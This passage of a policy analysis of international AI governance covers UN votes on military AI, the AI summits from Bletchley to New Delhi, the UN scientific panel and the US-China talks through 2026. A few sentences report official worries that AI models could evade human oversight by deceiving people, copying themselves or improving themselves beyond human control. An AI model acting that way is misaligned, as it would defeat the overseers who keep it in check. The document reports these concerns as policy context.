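The Netherlands and South Korea took the issue of military AI to the UN, where Russia has a vote and no host can exclude it. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from development to use, and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and North Korea voted against.

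*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) counts 31 states that submitted views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. In his June 2025 report, the Secretary-General recorded a complaint that the American declaration and the REAIM summits, though useful, could split the discussion and undermine more inclusive talks. He recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

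The second resolution, in 2025, took a small step in that direction by arranging three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting no. China appears to have voted yes in both 2024 and 2025, since it was not listed among the opponents or abstainers in either year.

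Russia explained its vote in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. It called the resolution an attempt to promote an "exclusively Western approach" based on "responsible use", and said international humanitarian law has no criteria for that concept. It named the REAIM summit as a format that leaves countries out. It also said that the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons can reduce errors, and it objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to giving companies and campaigners a role. It added that states could discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. The UN estimates that the Geneva exchanges would cost less than $80,000, so cost was probably not the main issue.

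Two abstainers shared parts of this view. Belarus complained that the resolution did not define its key concepts. Iran called "responsible application" ambiguous and selective, and added that a few countries must not monopolise the technology. These remarks reflect a suspicion that states with advanced AI will decide what counts as responsible and then use that standard against others. The United States objected for almost the opposite reason, fearing that others would use global rules to constrain it.

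The Geneva exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that Russia was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding and that participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. On 30 October the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

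Almost four times as many governments have therefore supported the resolutions as have supported the A Coruña text, but a yes vote requires less of them.

### The declaration under the Trump administration

The Political Declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so an endorsement stands until a government renounces it. Under President Biden, the United States hosted the first meeting of the endorsing states in March 2024, and they formed working groups to carry out the measures. A UN Web TV notice for an event about the declaration describes expert exchanges, sharing of best practices and help for states that lack expertise. This work needs a convenor, and American officials filled that role at the start.

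The present administration has since voted against the 2025 resolution, declined to endorse the A Coruña text and stayed away from the June exchanges. None of these decisions withdrew the American endorsement of the declaration. The declaration is less open to the administration's stated objection than the UN texts are, because it creates no global institution and leaves each military to supervise itself. Still, Washington's behaviour elsewhere suggests that the declaration has lost its main promoter. New American-led meetings of the endorsers would be evidence against this.

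### Whether such texts change what armies do

Supporters of voluntary texts expect them to work through defence ministries. A ministry that has endorsed a text can write its measures into military doctrine (the official guidance on how forces operate) and into specifications for new equipment. Companies bidding for contracts must then supply test results and records of their training data. Something similar has happened with private security firms. In 2008, 17 states backed the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on the duties of states that hire such firms. An industry code and technical standards followed, and the Pentagon now requires its private security contractors to meet one of those standards.

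With military AI, it is harder to show that a declaration came before national doctrine. In 2020, the Pentagon adopted the principle that its AI systems must have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems". The State Department put the same words into the February 2023 draft of the declaration. American doctrine shaped the declaration, and endorsing it required little or no change from the United States. The Pentagon can also change its doctrine without asking the other endorsers.

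Britain may be a better example of a country changing its practice. In November 2024, a year after it endorsed the declaration, its defence ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, which requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the risks of each system. This is the kind of change supporters predict. But the directive implements principles that Britain published in 2022, before both the declaration and the first summit, so it might well have appeared anyway. A more convincing case would be an endorser with no earlier policy whose new rules copied the declaration's measures and cited them as the reason.

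Critics object that the texts only restate existing law, which is true of the promises to obey international humanitarian law and partly true of those on legal reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons, but the United States never joined that protocol. Lawyers can also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon or a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36, and the declaration covers such software either way. No treaty specifically requires training against automation bias or records that an auditor can follow.

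The objection that nobody can check compliance is harder to answer. When US forces used Maven in Iran, no other endorser had a right to see its test results or to ask how long an operator spent on each target. The November text specifies that the auditors are a state's own defence personnel. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the measures, but each decides what is appropriate.

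The lack of verification matters more for some measures than for others. An army has little to gain by skipping software tests or operator training, because a faulty system may hit its own troops. A shared text can help here by giving less experienced militaries a list to work from. But a commander who pauses before a strike so that a person can examine the target may lose to one who does not. A government would therefore want to know that its rival was pausing too, and neither the declaration nor the summit texts give it any way to find out.

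## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

By 2026, neither the United States nor China would endorse the latest REAIM text on military AI. In February 2026, however, both endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi, as did Russia, Britain and the European Union. The declaration came from a separate series of summits, which deals mainly with civilian AI and began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The four summits in this series produced five main texts, all political declarations.

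### From catastrophic risk to economic opportunity

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, organised the first summit around the dangers of frontier models. He invited China but kept the meeting small. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cap at 100 people from 30 countries. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU affirmed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that do not do what their makers intend. Their promises were much milder than these warnings, as they resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", mainly by building a shared scientific picture of the risks and writing their own national policies.

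On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from ten companies and agreed that governments and developers should work together.

The following May, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They backed AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks, and promised to link them. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the most specific text of the series, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade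 human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its reasons are unclear. Brazil and Ireland, which also attended the Bletchley summit, are not on the list either.

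France changed the summits' focus in February 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries in Paris and announced more than €109 billion in promised investment. The AI Action Summit (2025) listed wider access to AI first among its priorities, which also included innovation, jobs and the environment. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention the thresholds, and the only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

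This emphasis suited the new Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. The United States still refused to sign the statement and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to give its reasons. CSIS relayed reports that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reports are plausible, but no American official has been quoted confirming them.

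Britain also refused, and gave nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the text. UKAI, an industry association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help British firms work with American partners. Britain's stated reason looks weaker because a year later it signed a text in New Delhi that does no more to address either complaint.

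India opened the fourth summit to the public, and about 300,000 people came. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a shared collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions, and recognise a library of tools for making AI trustworthy. All four are voluntary. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text.

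This time the United States signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also complained that UN talks on AI governance had an "atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation as long as it creates no binding rules or new governing bodies.

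The differences between the last two texts support that inference. In Paris, the signatories recommitted themselves to the UN talks and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi text omits all three and adds references to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". The New Delhi text also suited American business. In his speech, Kratsios promoted exports of American chips and models, with financing for developing countries, and a declaration in favour of wide adoption should help those sales.

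| Text | Operative words | What was new | Signed | Did not sign, and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A shared account of the dangers of frontier AI | United States, China, UK, EU | None of the four |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | "create or expand AI safety institutes" | Cooperation between the institutes | United States, UK, EU | China: reason unclear |
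| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "identify thresholds" | A plan to define severe risk before the next summit | United States, UK, EU | China: reason unclear |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | A platform for public-interest AI and a network to study AI's effect on jobs | China, EU | United States: none given. UK: too little on global governance and national security |
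| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "voluntary and non-binding" | Platforms for sharing AI tools, uses and research | United States, China, UK, EU | None of the four |

### Whether wide support required empty wording

The list of signatories grew from 29 names at Bletchley to 92 for New Delhi, including the EU and other international bodies. This growth is a poor measure of agreement, because the hosts decided how many governments to invite. The new subject did matter to developing countries, few of which build frontier models and many of which want affordable access to them. It did not satisfy everyone who had come to Bletchley. The published list of Paris signatories lacks the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. All of them except Türkiye later signed in New Delhi.

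Critics of the summits think the hosts obtained signatures without asking countries to commit to anything. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was too vague, according to CSIS. The New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments either, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted. Both Israel and Iran endorsed it in the month that American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began. China's signature may not reflect much interest in the meeting. One participant's impression, quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, was that Chinese participation was "almost none".

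The critics are mostly right, but the shift in subject from catastrophe at Bletchley to opportunity in New Delhi does not by itself explain why the texts commit governments to so little. The United States and China signed both texts, and both left each government free to decide what to do next. China was absent whenever governments took on specific joint work, such as the testing discussions at Bletchley and the cooperation between institutes agreed in Seoul. Its absence does not prove that it objected to the work, because the leaders' group consisted of the United States and its close partners, who may not have wanted China there.

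The United States declined to sign the Paris statement, even though the text was vague and asked almost nothing of it. If the reports about its motives are right, the administration objected to values and institutions that others might later invoke against it. Given what Vance said about safety, it would probably not have signed the Bletchley text either, so the summits may have had to turn to opportunity to keep the United States in the series after 2025.

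### The institutes, their network and the science report

Supporters of the summits can point to three bodies that still operate. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium that works with the American center also dropped the word, and its tasks now include promoting US-developed AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). China announced its own counterpart around the time of the Paris summit, but CSIS cautions that it does not work quite like the other two.

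The institutes' international network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026 to compare methods for evaluating models. China is not a member. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to restrict a dangerous ability, they would need a common way to measure it, but the network has so far developed its methods without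 China.

The International AI Safety Report has wider participation. Quartz reported that governments at Bletchley agreed to convene a global panel of experts inspired by the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition a week before Paris, and the second before New Delhi. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text, so they can take part without accepting the findings. By contrast, they negotiate the climate panel's summaries line by line. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel for the first edition.

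The report gives diplomats a common account of the evidence, including where scientists disagree. Ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim version and promised to support later ones. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report, although Bengio presented its second edition at the summit. A shared description of a danger can shorten negotiations but cannot make a government want to negotiate.

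The contacts are real, but the summits' supporters tend to overstate how far those contacts extend. The institutes' network mostly connects governments that already cooperate on security. The official talks between Washington and Beijing came out of meetings between the two presidents, and it is hard to show that the talks depended on the summits. Some European officials were so disappointed by the Paris summit that they told CSIS they might call for governments to end the series and concentrate on existing bodies, including the UN's. Switzerland has nevertheless agreed to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

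### Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact"

The summits' vocabulary returned most clearly in a later British proposal. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays a Politico report that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan and added some detail, warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and saying that nations should agree that people must always keep control of it.

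The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
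- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third closely resembles the "credible external evaluations" that ministers supported in Seoul, and the concern with keeping control goes back to Bletchley. But the guardrails are not yet commitments between states. Developers would do most of the work, so a government that joined would have to make companies on its territory report incidents and admit outside experts. The United States and China would have to impose these duties on the firms they are counting on to win the competition between them. Britain has not yet imposed such duties in a dedicated law. It wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at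 home.

Burnham's best practical offer is to let other countries draw on the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help governments that want independent checks but have nobody to carry them out. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham thinks waiting for the British-hosted summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

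The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the governments that matter most. But it works by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, and in September 2026 its members all backed an American framework for light regulation instead, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that the framework calls on governments to prefer existing regulators to new ones, and that members still disagree about safety.

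The two plans are compatible in principle, because an existing institute could check developers without a new regulator. It is harder to tell how much detail the G20 members would accept. Every member could endorse the statement that "AI does what we want" without changing its domestic policy. A promise to make developers report serious incidents within a fixed number of days would specify who must do what, and other governments could see whether it was kept.

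## The UN General Assembly and the rival American and Chinese proposals

In 2024 the United States and China each proposed a resolution on civilian AI to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus. Less than two years later, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, while China was promoting its own international AI organisation.

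### The two resolutions of 2024

The American-led text came first, in March. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) encourages states to test AI systems before release, to let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, and to promote human oversight, for example by having a person review automated decisions. It also calls on every government to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This last request specifies who should do what, as a norm must, but each government judges for itself whether its systems comply.

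American diplomats submitted the draft on 11 March with 55 sponsors, not including China. China was on the final list, which had more than 120 sponsors according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law.

The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July. It aims to give poorer countries the training, infrastructure and know-how to use and develop AI. It encourages richer states to run courses, share technology and set up joint laboratories, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face. According to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024), Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, argued that most people,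 especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it.

| Subject | American-led resolution, March 2024 | Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Encourages it | No request |
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Respect human rights, with no call to stop using any system |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "on mutually agreed terms" |
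| Non-discriminatory business environment | Recognises a need to work together towards one | Calls on the international community to provide one |
| The UN's role | "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" | "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Neither resolution mentions AI that evades human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, although both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, a few months earlier. The resolutions also don't limit the training of new models or promise a sum of money.

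The overlap helps explain why each power could sponsor the other's text. Both resolutions open with the same promise to bridge the "digital divides" between and within countries, which China had made its main theme. China's text reaffirms the American one by name and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Technology transfer takes place only "on mutually agreed terms", so the United States could support it and still refuse to share any particular chip or model. Opposing China's text would also have looked like opposing help for poor countries. According to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), the member states held four rounds of consultations, which gave them time to remove anything a major sponsor could not accept.

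The two governments could agree on wording about business conditions while wanting different things. China Daily presented the call for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment" as a main point of China's resolution. Nearly the same phrase was already in the American text. It may have been included in return for China's sponsorship, though that is a guess. China's version made it a direct request to the international community. Beijing can now cite that request against American export controls on chips, and Washington can answer that it never agreed that the controls were discriminatory.

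### A panel of scientists and an annual dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a political text on technology, to create a scientific panel and a forum on AI. They then negotiated for several months over how the two would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which restricts both bodies to civilian AI and gives neither authority over governments or companies.

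The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them. Each year the panel publishes a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that models are getting better at deceiving their testers, but it could not tell governments to ban such models. The panel's leaders brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views, but the resolution gives governments no right to approve the report.

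The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session, which states do not negotiate. But in 2027 the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

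The United States let this resolution pass by consensus, although it asked for a vote that same morning on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended, the American delegate demanded a vote and lost it by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American broadcaster WTOP (2026).

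The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) summarises the debate. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a state-owned bank.

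The American complaint does not fit the panel's mandate very well, since a body that may not prescribe anything cannot regulate. The complaint is more persuasive as a worry about what could follow. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, so an administration that wants no such treaty on AI has a reason to object early. Others also want to keep the experts within limits. In June 2026 India's ambassador told the panel's co-chairs, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, that its work must remain "firmly anchored" in the agreed mandate (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

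### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. On the same day the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in a discussion on "Bridging AI Divides", the theme of China's 2024 resolution, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

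Attendance was high, although counts differ. The co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) put the figures at more than 170 countries and 4,200 people.

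The summary lists subjects on which the co-chairs heard views converging, including closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. It records the discussion in the co-chairs' own words, and no government has to act on it.

### China's competing offer

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced China's own plan for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a statement of Chinese policy and has no members. In it, China argues that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that people should keep control of the technology, and that no state should use technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to hold others back. The quoted phrase plainly refers to American export controls. China also supports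 discussing an international institution for AI within the UN.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. On 1 November Xi presented the idea to the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. He wanted AI to become a "public good for the international community", according to ICAS (2025), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations.

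Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) names Guterres, the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The newspaper does not name the 28, list any duties they accepted or connect the partnerships to the proposed organisation. The guest list shows whom China was courting, but attendance is not evidence that the guests joined anything.

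These partnerships are therefore weak evidence of support for Chinese rules. A government might join to get training for its engineers or cheap models for its hospitals, and have no opinion on who should write global standards. Chinese companies can make an attractive offer because they released a series of capable, low-cost models in 2026. The published proposals would not limit what those companies may build.

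China's plans also partly conflict. Its diplomats want the UN at the centre, but its leaders promote a separate organisation that China would be well placed to lead. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi suggested that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". That could leave the other 191 UN members with little to decide. Wang may have meant only that the two largest AI powers should prepare proposals for everyone else, which would be a sensible way to reach a rule that both would keep.

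### The American objection

The Trump administration objects to global AI rules on grounds of sovereignty and competition. At the vote in February its delegate spoke "with sovereignty in mind", and Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi later that month. The administration argues that such rules would slow American companies down and give decisions about a strategic technology to an organisation not competent to make them.

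President Trump repeated the objection at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.

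Reports differ on whether Trump vowed to block "robust regulation" or "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust" and takes the quotation from the White House press pool, a small group of journalists who report on behalf of the rest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) and Castillo and Kurtenbach's Associated Press account, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), have "globalist". The two words sound somewhat alike, so one group of reporters may have misheard. "Globalist" would limit the objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would extend it to strict laws at home. Either version rules out American support for a strong UN regime.

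At the same summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He also announced $20 million for APEC cooperation on digital technology, clean energy and small businesses. That is a small sum compared with the billions of dollars a single large AI data centre can cost.

The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, so the American fear of UN control seems exaggerated. For Washington, a more realistic danger is that other countries would copy UN recommendations into their own laws. American companies that sell there would have to comply with those laws, whatever their government thought of the original text.

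The administration is willing to regulate AI across borders when it writes the rules and decides on the exceptions. A few days before Trump's speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require American licences for advanced chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them remotely.

### Legitimacy and the search for supporters

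The first argument for the UN is that countries affected by AI rules should have a say in them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China. Other countries will feel the effects of decisions made there, and at the UN they can at least question those decisions on the record. Before the February vote, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance. Its members are also more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write. If dangerous models can run in any country with a data centre, a rule that only rich states accept will leave gaps.

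The opposing view is that the powers go to the UN to collect supporters and have no intention of binding themselves. The 2024 resolutions fit this view well, since each sponsor wrote a text that required no change in its own behaviour and then advertised how many countries backed it. Chinese state media and commentators also saw the Shanghai partnerships as part of a competition. According to Asia Times, they argued that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the 28 countries had signed up. Some of them suspect the United States of using those talks to impose global rules that suit itself, and Washington has similar suspicions about the UN.

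The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view of the two powers. China supports the UN's work more than the United States does, but it has given up little by doing so, because no resolution on civilian AI restricts a Chinese model or gives outsiders a right to inspect one. The United States was at least candid about the reasons for its 2026 vote.

But the sceptics may underrate what poorer states can gain from being recruited. When two powers compete for its support, a government can ask each for training, computing time or better terms. Through bargaining, developing countries have also obtained things that neither power could easily have given them alone, including seats on the scientific panel and an annual meeting open to any government. In August 2025 the Group of 77 warned others not to mistake its "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations for a willingness to give up its priorities.

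That bargaining position has limits. Thailand's prime minister went to Shanghai in July, and by November the proposed American licensing rule covered chips for Thailand's data centres. A vote in the General Assembly does not get a country an exemption from such a rule, and Chinese suppliers can only partly replace American chips.

The 2027 consultations in New York will be a better test of the UN's usefulness than attendance in Geneva was. The "common understandings" will add nothing to the 2024 resolutions if they only repeat that AI should be safe and inclusive. But if they include a request for states that host frontier developers to publish test results or report serious incidents, the United States and China would each have to accept or refuse a specific duty in front of the countries whose support they want.

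## The US-China government dialogue on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. In November 2023, their presidents agreed to start government talks on it. The talks lapsed after one round, held in Geneva in May 2024, which is the only publicly documented meeting on AI alone. At other meetings, the two governments discussed AI alongside trade, Taiwan and other business. In September 2026, Xi Jinping and a different American president made much the same agreement as in 2023.

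| Meeting | Who led | AI on the agenda | What the governments published | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Whether to open government talks | Separate readouts, both announcing talks | Strong: both sides published the commitment |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US: Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center. China: the foreign ministry's North America department | Risks of AI and its global governance | Separate readouts with no joint result | Strong on the fact of the meeting and each side's complaints |
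| Beijing, 13 to 15 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Guardrails, and keeping models away from non-state groups | A Chinese announcement of a dialogue, and American interviews | Moderate: one government's statement, partly supported by the other's officials |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | US: Scott Bessent, with Jamieson Greer. China: He Lifeng | Shared risks, and an alert system for incidents | One sentence in the Chinese readout | Weak on content: mostly American remarks to the press |
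| Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Separate texts in almost the same words | Strongest of the six |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Safety risks and human control | A Chinese readout, and an interview with Bessent | Moderate to weak: no matching text |

### The mismatch in Geneva

Chhabra and Center led the American delegation in Geneva. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States. The science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry took part in supporting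 roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The United States and China chose delegates suited to different purposes. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks and misuse of AI, while China wanted to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used their climate talks to do. China's diplomats therefore had good reason to raise whatever was damaging the relationship, which in 2024 included American limits on chip sales. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

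The readouts fit that explanation. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Both governments wanted to keep talking, but they announced no joint statement, project or rule.

Analysts disagree about how technical the American team was. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a group of technical experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the channel as the work of generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council, and gives this as the main reason it did not outlast the Biden administration. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy and so knew the subject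 better than diplomats from a regional department, but neither ran an organisation that tests AI models or had the power to withhold one from release. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but this needs better evidence, since Geopolitechs' summary of the two readouts does not mention it.

### A second start in Beijing

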